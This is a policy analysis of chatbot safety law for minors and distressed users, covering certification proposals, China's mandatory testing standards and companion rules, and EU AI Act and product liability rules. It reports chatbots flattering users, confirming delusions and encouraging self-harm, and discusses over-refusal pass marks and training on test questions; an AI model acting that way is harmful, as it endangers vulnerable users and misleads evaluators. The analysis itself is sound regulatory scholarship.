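The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has published one of the most complete cases against strict chatbot laws. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, accepts that recent deaths show a need for effective rules, but thinks many bills would do more harm than good. She prefers parental controls, crisis referrals, a signal from the device that the user is a child, and safety standards that the industry develops itself. Her paper is about duties of care, bans and restrictions on content, but most of her objections apply even more strongly to certification.

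One objection is that certification would delay benefits. By Ambrose's figures, shortages of mental health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans, and a chatbot is available at night when a lonely teenager may have nobody else to talk to. If a company has built a safer or more helpful chatbot, people use something worse or go without while it waits for a certificate. Evaluators would tend to be too slow because they would face public anger if a chatbot they certified later contributed to a death. They would not be blamed for delaying a chatbot that would have prevented deaths, since nobody can identify the people it would have helped.

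Ambrose also objects that a duty to prevent "harm" is so vague that companies will overcorrect and make it harder for minors to reach helpful information about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. The model bill would add strict liability to such a duty and define harm to include emotional and developmental harm. Detailed state standards could reduce the vagueness, but they would become outdated. A rule written for today's text conversations could miss a failure that appears only when a user talks to a chatbot aloud for hours. Euronews (2026) raised a related doubt about plans to "crash-test" AI for children, because the products update continuously and behave differently across settings.

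Ambrose warns of a patchwork of state laws, and the model bill would multiply the work by requiring a separate evaluation in each state that adopted it. Even far lighter rules have met resistance. KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?* reports that in Utah, AI policy experts worried that two bills requiring child safety plans and protections against inappropriate conversations might stifle progress.

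Certification could also protect the largest companies from competition. OpenAI can afford a compliance department, and its existing chatbots would stay on sale during its first evaluation, while a start-up could earn nothing until it passed. Large companies would also have more influence over the standards. The industry has contributed heavily to many state chatbot bills, and some that became law in 2026 exempt most of the most popular chatbots, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). A company that helped write the certification standard could make it fit its own product and exclude a rival's unusual design.

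Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what the model bill would cost, and neither the Future of Life Institute nor Ambrose gives a figure. The closest evidence, which is indirect and weak, is a planned budget in a funding request, Manifund's *An independent open source safety benchmark for frontier LLMs and AI agents*. It allots $9,000 of computing for multi-turn tests on 8 to 12 models, or about $750 to $1,125 per model. Those tests concern hacking the safeguards and controlling AI agents, not children in crisis.

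Clinicians would cost more than computing. If they spent ten minutes on each of 600 conversations per evaluation and charged $150 an hour, their time would cost $15,000. Adding about $1,000 of computing per evaluation, 64 evaluations a year would cost roughly $1 million in one state and $10 million in ten. A large developer could easily afford this, but it could ruin a small one. These prices are invented and leave out the cost of the company's own staff and of delay. The bill's sliding fees could spare small firms much of the cost of testing, but would not shorten the delay.

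Advocates of a duty of care reply that safety rules can help an industry. Nonnecke points to the government's five-star crash ratings, which gave carmakers a reason to compete on safety once buyers paid attention to them. American carmaking still contributes $1.2 trillion a year to the economy, and toymaking over $155 billion. She expects parents would likewise choose safer chatbots. Publishing evaluators' reports could lead them to do so, if they could compare the reports.

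The examples support a duty of care better than they support certification. American carmakers certify their own cars against federal standards and can sell cars with poor star ratings. Toys are a closer match, since an approved laboratory must test children's toys before they go on sale, but a toy's personality does not change every month, as a chatbot's can. Nonnecke's answer about start-ups depends on reasonableness, which lets a court expect less of a small firm, whereas certification and strict liability make no such allowance. The Future of Life Institute says its bill "supports innovation" but gives no evidence.

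The critics' arguments also have weaknesses. Ambrose treats the fact that users like flattery as a reason to leave it alone, and cites the study by Cheng and colleagues. But participants in that study also became less willing to apologise after a chatbot flattered them. The model bill would forbid optimising a chatbot for agreeability when it serves minors, and OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in April 2025 shows why such a rule might be useful. One objection to Ambrose's preference for industry standards is that companies can abandon voluntary promises when they become expensive.

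Ambrose herself praises a Utah law that requires mental health chatbots to be developed with licensed therapists and tested to ensure that they pose no greater risk than therapy with a human. If testing is reasonable for a chatbot sold as a therapist, it is hard to see why a general assistant should be exempt when more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning in their conversations with it. Her objections are much more persuasive against an approval process that delays every update than against testing itself.

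### Licensing a product that produces speech

American courts are more hostile to laws that require permission before speech, known as prior restraints, than to laws that punish harmful speech afterwards. A damages award for a dangerous reply affects that reply and others like it, but refusing to certify a chatbot would block everything it might have written, including homework help and political argument. Companies have already used free speech as a defence in damages suits, and they would have a stronger case against a certification requirement.

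In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that required cinemas to get a state board's approval before showing a film. The Court held that a state licensing films must decide quickly, go to court itself to defend a refusal, and allow a prompt ruling from a judge. The model bill sets no deadline for the evaluator and gives the operator no specific right of appeal. If courts treated chatbots like films, the bill would probably fail for those reasons alone.

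A state could answer that it was licensing a product, not censoring messages. That argument is convincing for data practices and deceptive selling, which an evaluator can check without judging opinions. It is much less convincing for emotional dependency, because the evaluator has to decide which kinds of conversation are bad for a child. Ambrose asks whether a conversation about sexual orientation would count as sexual, and officials in different states would answer differently. She thinks letting governments decide which content harms children would probably violate the First Amendment. A governor hostile to a chatbot's politics could also appoint officials who would write the standards to exclude it.

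Courts have blocked many state laws on children's online safety on First Amendment grounds (Axios, *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*, 2026). Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) say they drafted a rival model bill, *People-First Chatbot Bill*, to withstand constitutional challenges. A 30-day limit on decisions and a quick appeal to a judge could make the Future of Life Institute's version safer from such challenges. Its standards for conversations could focus on practical help with suicide or violence, sexual exploitation of minors, and failure to offer crisis help, leaving vaguer concepts such as developmental harm to research and publication.

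The bill's breadth is another weakness. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a law against indecent material online partly because it would have kept adults from material they had a right to see. The model bill would require certificates for chatbots that adults use, under standards written to protect children. A state could instead require a certificate only for the version minors are allowed to use, and OpenAI already offers a separate version for teenagers. That would be easier to defend in court, but it would work only as well as the company's age checks, and the certificate would not protect adults in crisis.

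## China's required tests for public chatbots

China has required companies to assess public chatbots since 2023, so it offers some evidence of what happens when testing is mandatory. Its system is less demanding than the Future of Life Institute's model bill because companies can test their own chatbots. However, it sets numerical pass marks, which Adam's Law lacks. The tests also enforce political censorship.

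### How a company files a chatbot

Seven government bodies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August, only four months after the first draft (Chen, *Five Key Points of the Interim Measures*, 2023). They apply most heavily to services with "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes" (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026), a phrase broad enough to cover most public chatbots.

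The company behind such a service must assess the service's security, then file or register it. According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, by the consultancy AppInChina, a company that built, fine-tuned or hosts the model itself must file the service with the regulator. A company whose app calls a model that another company has filed only has to register the app with local officials. Generative products need a separate filing for their algorithms, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

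By the end of 2024, companies had filed 302 services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* (2024). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* counts 446 more in 2025, which brought the total to 748. By 31 October 2026, there were 1,245 filed services and another 955 registered apps, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026).

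These figures include only successful filings. The CAC did not report in its announcement how many companies applied, failed or gave up, or how long the successful ones waited. The regulator completed 133 filings in September and October, but each could have taken weeks or most of a year.

### What the tests measure

The numbers come from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee released in February 2024. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's translation of the successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), shows that it kept the main thresholds. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped draft the new standard.

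Both documents list 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine and counselling. The company writes its own banks of test questions, updates them at least monthly and draws random samples from them.

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
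|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of replies contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

A 90% pass mark allows 100 bad replies in 1,000, but the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower because this test, like OpenAI's own, uses questions about known dangers and is run on the model without its filters.

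The pass mark is a bigger problem for rare but grave failures. Encouraging self-harm most naturally falls under "endangerment of the physical or mental health of another", and the question bank needs only 20 questions on that risk. A random sample of 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 would include about ten of these. A model could answer all ten dangerously, get everything else right and score 99%. A separate pass mark for each risk, with many more questions on the gravest ones, would prevent this.

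The standard's model tests also do not require a simulated user or a conversation of any particular length. They can therefore miss emotional manipulation that builds up over several messages, even if each message complies with the rules, a problem the legal scholar Chen Zihan describes in *Legal Daily*'s *Extending the Norms of AI Governance* (2026).

The 2025 standard recommends building a bank of risky questions, using it to improve the model and then testing again. It does not clearly require the company to keep those questions out of the final test, so a high score may partly reflect training on the same questions.

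### A safe model that fails for refusing too much

Suppose a company tests a new model. Its staff find a listed risk in 40 of 1,000 replies, a score of 96%, and the software check gives a similar result. The model refuses 294 (98%) of the 300 questions it should refuse. But it also refuses 24 (8%) of the 300 questions it should answer. The limit is 15, so the model fails.

The cause might be training that taught the model to refuse any question mentioning an ethnic minority or a disease. The company retrains it to be less cautious. The model now refuses only 13 harmless questions (4.3%), but its refusals of forbidden questions also fall from 294 to 287 (95.7%), two above the minimum. The model passes if its content score has stayed above 90%.

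The pair of refusal tests is the best idea in the Chinese standard, because the cap stops a general chatbot from passing by refusing everything. Neither the model bill nor Adam's Law has anything similar.

But the cap on refusals would do little for people in distress. The bank of questions that a model should answer must include at least 20 on health, so a sample of 300 might contain a dozen of them. A model that refused all of these but answered everything else would have a refusal rate of 4% and pass. None of the 20 has to come from someone who is grieving or suicidal. An American or European version of the test could require a few hundred such questions and ask clinicians to judge the replies.

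Failing a test does not automatically keep a model off the market. Under the 2024 document, the company marks the requirement as not met, explains why and describes its plan for meeting it. The overall verdict is then that the company has "partially" met the requirements, and the document does not specify whether the regulator will accept that. If the company did the assessment itself, at least three people must sign the report, including the company's legal representative and the people in charge of the safety and legal reviews. Signing makes it harder for executives to claim later that nobody told them about a bad result.

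### Censorship in the same score

CSET notes that some of the listed risks, such as leaks of personal information, are widely recognised internationally, while others are specific to China's tightly censored internet. The list's first group includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image, but also violence and pornography, so censorship and user protection overlap even within that group.

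The required number of questions reflects the drafters' priorities. Each of the eight risks under "socialist core values" needs at least 50 questions, 400 in all, compared with 20 for physical and mental health. The bank of questions the model should refuse has to cover only those eight risks and nine kinds of discrimination, so a company could pass the refusal test without asking the model for a method of suicide.

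Even the cap on over-refusal has a political use. Together with the limits on content, it pushes models towards giving approved answers. The questions a model must not refuse cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that declined to discuss politics at all could fail. Any answers it gives must not breach socialist core values.

One pass rate covers all 31 risks, so the public cannot know from a high score whether the model is safe for a teenager in crisis, follows the Communist Party line, or both. Separate scores for each risk would make the two easier to tell apart.

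Opponents of state testing can reasonably cite China as a warning. Question banks, random samples and pass marks work equally well for preventing suicide and suppressing dissent, and a government that controls the list of risks can add to it. American courts would probably block a test for political loyalty. A legislature could reduce the risk further by fixing the permitted categories in the statute, barring any test of political opinion and publishing sample questions. It should also avoid categories as vague as "false and harmful information", which is on the Chinese list.

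### The 2026 rules on human-like services

The CAC published draft rules for companion services on 27 December 2025. It issued the final version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They cover services that provide ongoing emotional interaction by simulating a person's character and way of talking, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Customer service, work assistants and study tools are exempt unless they provide such interaction.

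| Concern | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Not produce content that encourages or glorifies either; respond to extreme emotions with calming words and encouragement to seek help; intervene when a life is at risk and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Dependence | Not flatter users excessively or induce addiction; remind dependent users that they are talking to an AI; show how long they have been talking after every two hours of continuous use; let them leave at once |
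| Minors | Not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18; get a guardian's consent for other companion services for under-14s; identify minors and move them to a restricted mode with time limits and parental controls |

According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the draft went further on suicide by requiring a human to take over the conversation when a user talked about carrying it out. Latham & Watkins' summary of the final rules doesn't mention this duty. Han Kun (2026), a Chinese law firm, adds that operators have to contact a guardian or emergency contact only when necessary. This leaves some room to protect a child from an abusive guardian, though Adam's Law does so more clearly.

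The CAC's December draft would also have banned services that imitate an elderly user's relatives. The final rules instead require warnings and guidance for elderly users, according to Latham & Watkins.

An operator must send a safety assessment to the provincial regulator when it launches a companion service or changes one significantly, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers how the operator recognises and responds to users in extreme situations, how it protects minors, and how long people use the service. App stores must check that an operator has completed its assessment and filings before listing its app.

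These topics are much closer than the 31 risks to the harms alleged in the American lawsuits, but the rules set no pass mark for them. Zhang Linghan, a law professor named among the drafters of the national test standard, told Feng for *The Transformation of Human-like Interaction Services* (2026) that the hardest problem is deciding when an operator must step in. No numerical standard defines addiction or how distressed a user must be before a human is needed. *Precise Regulation of Human-like AI Interaction Services* (Dong and Wang, 2026) proposes adding a risk test before release and considering users' mental state when deciding who needs special protection.

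General assistants are the largest gap in China's rules. In *From "Functional Drift" to "Cost Pressure"*, Zhang Ying (2026) asks whether it makes sense to classify services by type when an assistant like ChatGPT can also foster dependence or contribute to a suicide. A student might use a homework assistant for months before confiding in it, and the company may not notice that its exempt study tool has become a companion. California's definition is better here because it depends on what the chatbot can do.

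The fines are small. An operator whose violation harms someone's life or health can be fined at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) where no other law sets a penalty. Adam's Law, by contrast, multiplies its penalties by the number of affected children. The regulator's power to shut down a service matters far more to a large Chinese company than these fines.

### Costs, withdrawn features and innovation

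No reliable public estimate of compliance costs exists. The human part of the required testing is fairly cheap. Staff must check at least 1,000 replies for safe content and 600 for refusals, and read 4,000 items of training data. At two minutes a reply and one minute an item, that would take one person about 120 hours, or three working weeks. Documenting the training data, waiting for the regulator and interpreting vague rules probably cost much more.

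Vague rules seem to have had the most visible effect. Three of China's most popular assistants, Doubao, Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao, withdrew their custom chatbot features around the time the companion rules took effect, and many users complained of losing characters they had confided in. In *New Rules on Human-like AI Take Effect* (Song and Wen, 2026), Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, attributes the withdrawals mainly to high compliance costs and uncertainty. Zhang Linghan thinks the platforms had too many user-made characters to check one by one.

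This is good evidence for the objection that vague duties make companies overcorrect. The companies removed harmless characters along with harmful ones, and nobody has measured how many of each they removed. They may also have had commercial motives, since Doubao had just begun charging for office features. Xue expects little effect on the wider industry.

The strongest reply to the innovation objection is that Chinese companies have continued to release competitive models under compulsory testing. *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026) reports that the country had 602 million users in December 2025, up 141.7% in a year. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports 55,000 new companies in six months. It is therefore hard to argue that any testing requirement will cripple an AI industry.

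But the figures do not rule out that testing held companies back. Chinese companies might have released more without it, and the count of filed services leaves out any company that gave up. ChatGPT is not officially available in China, so domestic companies compete at home mostly with rivals that face the same rules. The test requirements also apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so companies can still develop models in-house and sell them abroad.

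China's experience is weakest as evidence about strict certification, because its tests are much lighter. The standard requires an in-house reassessment after an important update, not a new outside evaluation, and an app built on a filed model needs only local registration. These two rules spare Chinese companies most of the delay the model bill would cause, and American legislators could adopt both without adopting the list of political risks.

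### Whether the tests protect people in distress

There is little evidence that China's tests have made chatbots safer for distressed users. The CAC's announcements include no test scores, and Liao and colleagues tested no Chinese products in their simulated crises. Song and Wen describe a case from June 2025, nearly two years after the interim measures took effect, in which a chatbot reportedly drew a 10-year-old girl into sexual conversation and encouraged her to cut her wrists. They do not say whether the company had filed the chatbot, but compulsory assessment evidently did not keep every dangerous product away from children.

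In April and May 2026, Feng's newspaper ran its own tests of several companion apps and found that users could skip the youth mode with one tap. After the new rules took effect, one app had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including one presented as a 16-year-old girl. The reporters were looking for misconduct and did not simulate suicidal users, so their findings help show how well the rules are enforced but not how the apps respond in a crisis.

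Other apps have changed more. *Drawing Safety Boundaries for "AI Companionship"* (Zhong, 2026) found that several now require adults to give their name, identity number and an emergency contact, and that some lock minors out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. An emergency contact could save a life if the chatbot recognises the danger. But someone in despair may decide not to talk if they must first give an identity number, especially in a country where the same companies must police political speech.

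Since the rules took effect, the CAC has listed only one human-like service in its announcements of new filings, in the September and October batch. That number probably understates compliance, because companion apps that use another company's filed model can register locally instead. Researchers could learn much more by giving the most popular Chinese companion apps the same simulated crises that Liao and colleagues gave Replika and Character.AI, and repeating the test as operators submit their assessments.

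## European rules on model evaluation and defective software

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them for large-scale dangers, but unlike China's rules, it sets no fixed pass marks. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, lets people claim compensation when defective software injures them. Neither law requires a regulator to approve a consumer chatbot before its release, though a chatbot sold to diagnose or treat an illness may need certification under separate medical device rules.

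### Which models and risks the AI Act covers

The EU AI Act's testing duty applies to models, not to the chatbots built on them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods and document their attempts to make the models misbehave. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and whose effects, for example on public health, can spread at scale. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

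The models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok almost certainly qualify. The duty does not cover a companion app that runs on a small model, even though companion apps were among the worst performers in Liao and colleagues' simulated crises. Adam's Law has the opposite gap, because it binds the operator but not a developer that only licenses its model.

The details are in a code of practice that the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

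The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This covers a campaign to swing an election, but does not clearly cover a chatbot that gradually confirms one user's paranoia, because nobody is targeting anyone. A flattering chatbot with hundreds of millions of users arguably does distort the beliefs of a large population, and the Code specifically mentions personalised persuasion over many messages. But "strategic" implies a purpose, and sycophancy is usually a by-product of training.

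The Code also names "public mental health" among the further risks a company must consider, but the company decides whether that risk is systemic. It could decide that it is not, because small and outdated models also flatter people, so the danger is not specific to advanced ones. The best argument against that conclusion is that many people in distress use the largest chatbots. The Code allows either conclusion, so a company can comply without ever simulating a user in crisis. It would still have to explain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, how it identified its risks.

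### Who tests, and who decides

A signatory must imagine how each risk could cause harm, test the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and compare the result with limits it has set itself. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards and repeat the process before going ahead.

The Code sets a higher standard for evaluations than for safeguards. Evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice that developers already accept. That comes close to the highest feasible standard. Safeguards need only be "appropriate" for reducing the risk to the level the company considers acceptable, so a company may not have to use the best safeguards available.

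Qualified outsiders must also test the model, with enough time and access to do it properly. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. A company can skip the outside test if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any.

The company must send its report to the AI Office by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim version on time. The report must justify the release and describe how the company reached its decision, which goes further than Adam's Law. It must also include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Five are too few to check a failure rate. If a chatbot fails in 10% of conversations, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five shows a failure.

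A company must reassess a model before releasing a deliberate change to it only if the change materially undermines the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. This spares companies most of the delay that the Future of Life Institute's model bill would cause. An update like ChatGPT's in April 2025 would therefore probably need no new assessment unless the company had already treated sycophancy or mental health as a systemic risk.

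The rules give more weight to harm to one person once it has happened. Signatories must report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to someone's physical or mental health within 15 days. They must report even if they only suspect a reasonable likelihood that the model led to the harm. The AI Office could use these reports to spot a pattern of harm that companies had not tested for.

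### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a systemic risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can also fine a company that withholds information or refuses access to its model.

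European legislators have delayed other parts of the Act. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a new regulation postponed the duties for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The delay makes little difference to ordinary chatbots, which are not on the high-risk list unless a company sells them for a listed use.

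Two other sets of rules already apply to chatbots of any size. One has required companies since August to disclose that users are talking to an AI. Disclosure is unlikely to do much to protect users from sycophancy, since Cheng and colleagues found that flattery affected people just as much when they knew it came from an AI.

Since February 2025, the Act has also banned harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*. Unlike the Code's definition, these bans protect individuals. But the manipulation ban covers only subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the exploitation ban covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. A company whose chatbot is simply too agreeable would have a reasonable defence to both.

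### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It imposes strict liability and counts software as a product, even if people use it over the internet or for free. In Europe, this largely settles whether software is a product or a service, a dispute that is still delaying the ChatGPT lawsuits in California.

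A company can still argue that a chatbot's words fall outside the directive, which excludes "information" such as the content of an e-book. In *VI v Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product just because it printed dangerous health advice, which had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot's reply resembles that advice in some ways, but the chatbot's software generates the reply, whereas the newspaper only printed a columnist's text. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. A claimant has a stronger case if the complaint is about how the software works over weeks rather than about one bad sentence.

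Compensation covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to the preamble, this means certified harm that affects a person's general health and could require treatment. Grief over a chatbot's changed personality would not usually qualify, nor would dependence that no doctor has diagnosed.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including some misuse, and a warning does not make an unsafe product safe. A company could not escape liability merely by writing in its terms that distressed people must not confide in the chatbot.

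The claimant must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. But once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. For a chatbot, that could include the results of multi-turn tests. The directive also has several presumptions, which the company can rebut.

| The court presumes | If the claimant shows | Possible chatbot case |
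|---|---|---|
| A defect | The company did not disclose evidence as ordered | It withholds its tests of long conversations |
| A defect | The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | It exploited a disabled user's vulnerability |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the injury | It urges self-harm in reply to a cooking question |
| Causation | The product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect | A chatbot that endorses delusions makes one worse |
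| A defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult, but the point is likely to be true | Nobody can trace a reply through the model |

A court might also presume that a product is defective if the company skipped an evaluation required by the AI Act. The company could argue that the evaluation was meant to prevent systemic risks, not one person's illness. Breaking the Code alone should not trigger the presumption, because the Code is voluntary.

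Manufacturers are normally not liable for a defect that arose after they put a product on the market, but they are liable if the defect came from an update they controlled or from the lack of an update needed for safety. This rule suits chatbots because they remain under the company's control for as long as it can update them.

A chatbot released before the new rules start on 9 December stays under the old ones until the company substantially modifies it. Unless a product safety law sets a different threshold, an update counts as substantial only if it increases or alters the danger and changes the product in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. A company could argue that it had always planned to update its chatbot, but it would find it harder to present a wholly new model as the old product.

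### When nobody could have discovered the defect

Under the development risk defence, a company escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so it doesn't matter what the company itself knew or what its competitors usually do. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the Court of Justice held that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. A published study would therefore count against every developer, but a rival's secret test results probably would not. The defence will succeed less often as companies and outside testers publish more.

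The defence is unlikely to work for sycophancy and reinforced delusion, because OpenAI described both problems in 2025 and other researchers have published tests for them. Rarity is also a weak excuse, because a tester who runs enough varied conversations will probably find even a rare failure. The defence is more plausible for harm that appears only after a year of daily voice conversations, if nobody has yet studied people for that long. The claimant might also struggle to prove causation in such a case.

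The defence depends on whether a defect could be found, whereas the highest feasible standard also depends on whether it could be fixed. Suppose a company has installed every safeguard that exists but knows that its chatbot still gives dangerous replies in 1% of simulated crises. It has met the highest feasible standard, but it can't use the defence because it already knows about the problem. It would have to argue that the public cannot reasonably expect a chatbot to be any safer. In this respect, the directive may be stricter than the highest feasible standard.

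Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a product is not defective just because a better product or a later update exists. A claimant can use a safer competitor as evidence of what the public may expect, but a company does not have to match the safest chatbot on the market. This is more lenient than American law, where a safer alternative can do more to help a claimant show a design defect.

The wording is also unclear about timing. The company can rely on the state of knowledge when it released the product "or" while the product was under its control. It might argue that it is protected if the defect was unknown at release, even if researchers exposed it a month later. The preamble does not settle this, because one passage mentions only the period of control and another gives both alternatives. Judging the company by what was known throughout the period of control makes more sense for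 a product it can change quickly.

Member states may limit the defence by keeping existing exceptions, or by creating new ones for specific types of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. A country could try to remove the defence for companion chatbots on public health grounds, but it would have to notify the Commission and wait up to six months. According to a survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026), Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden have chosen to keep the defence, some with exceptions. Finland's draft does not include it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes exceptions for medicines in Hungary and genetic engineering in Germany, but none for chatbots.

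### Which countries have acted

Each member state had to write the directive into national law by 9 December. Reed Smith found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts and seven had taken initial steps. The other five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress.

Germany has since caught up. Its parliament passed the law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the new rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. In Austria, the government still had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

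Delay matters because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. An Austrian injured in January might have to rely on the old national law, which judges would interpret in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allowed. The injured person might also be able to sue the Austrian state for missing the deadline, but that would be a separate and uncertain case.

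### A delusion reinforced over six weeks

Suppose a large developer releases a new chatbot in Germany in January 2027. A 45-year-old man tells it that his neighbours are sending him coded threats with their window lights. For six weeks it agrees with him and helps him decode the messages. He stops working, and a psychiatrist diagnoses a psychotic disorder. He loses €12,000 in wages and has spent €5,000 on cameras.

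The AI Act required the developer to evaluate the model before release, but the developer may have decided that mental health was not a systemic risk and run no tests with delusional users. Once it learns of the case and suspects that its model contributed, the developer has 15 days under the Code to report the harm. The Commission could then investigate how the company had assessed its risks, but the man would receive nothing from any fine.

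His claim for compensation depends on the directive. He has been diagnosed with a recognised injury, and few people would expect a chatbot to confirm a persecutory delusion for six weeks. The chat transcript and a medical report should make the claim plausible enough for a court to order the company to disclose its tests and any internal warnings about his account. If the company refuses, the court will presume that the chatbot was defective.

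Causation is harder to prove, because psychosis can begin without any chatbot. German judges normally have to be practically certain of a disputed fact. If expert witnesses put the chance that the chatbot caused or worsened the claimant's illness at 65%, he would probably lose under that standard. But if the judge accepts that proof is excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that causation is likely, and the company must then rebut it. Records showing that he was already ill in December might rebut the claim that the chatbot started the illness, but not the claim that it made the illness worse.

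He could recover the lost wages if they resulted from the injury. He is less likely to recover the cost of the cameras, since the directive does not cover purely financial loss and he would have to show that he bought them because of the illness the chatbot caused. The company could not credibly claim that nobody knew chatbots could reinforce delusions. It might try to reduce the award by proving that he was partly at fault, for example by ignoring advice to see a doctor, but a court may be reluctant to blame a psychotic man for trusting the chatbot that agreed with him.

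The developer of a small companion app might have no duty to evaluate the model it uses, but a user harmed by the app could still seek compensation. If the model itself was defective, the user could also sue the company that supplied it, which would help if the app's operator went bankrupt.

### Objections from industry and consumer groups

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, complaining that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The complaint is partly justified, since terms such as "appropriate" leave a company unsure what the AI Office will accept. More detailed rules would be more predictable but would become outdated faster. A company that rejects the Code must still comply with the Act and find another way to show that it does.

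Business groups have also objected that the directive's presumptions effectively reverse the burden of proof. The reversal is only partial, because the claimant must first show that the point in dispute is likely or prove some other fact, such as a broken safety rule. The company also holds most of the evidence. But the objection is fair in mental health cases, because a company can seldom prove why a particular person became ill, so whichever side has to prove the cause may well lose.

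Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that national differences could encourage claimants to seek out the most favourable court. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties". The directive bars countries from adopting stricter or weaker rules except where it gives them a choice, so the courts may have to decide whether the Finnish and Swedish wording is lawful.

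Consumer groups thought the reform left too much for injured people to prove. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, wanted lawmakers to reverse the burden of proof and abolish the development risk defence, which protects companies from liability for defects nobody could have discovered at the time. Opponents usually reply that insurers cannot price such risks and that small software companies would suffer most. Finland has managed without the defence for decades, but that is weak evidence about chatbots because the old rules did not clearly cover software.

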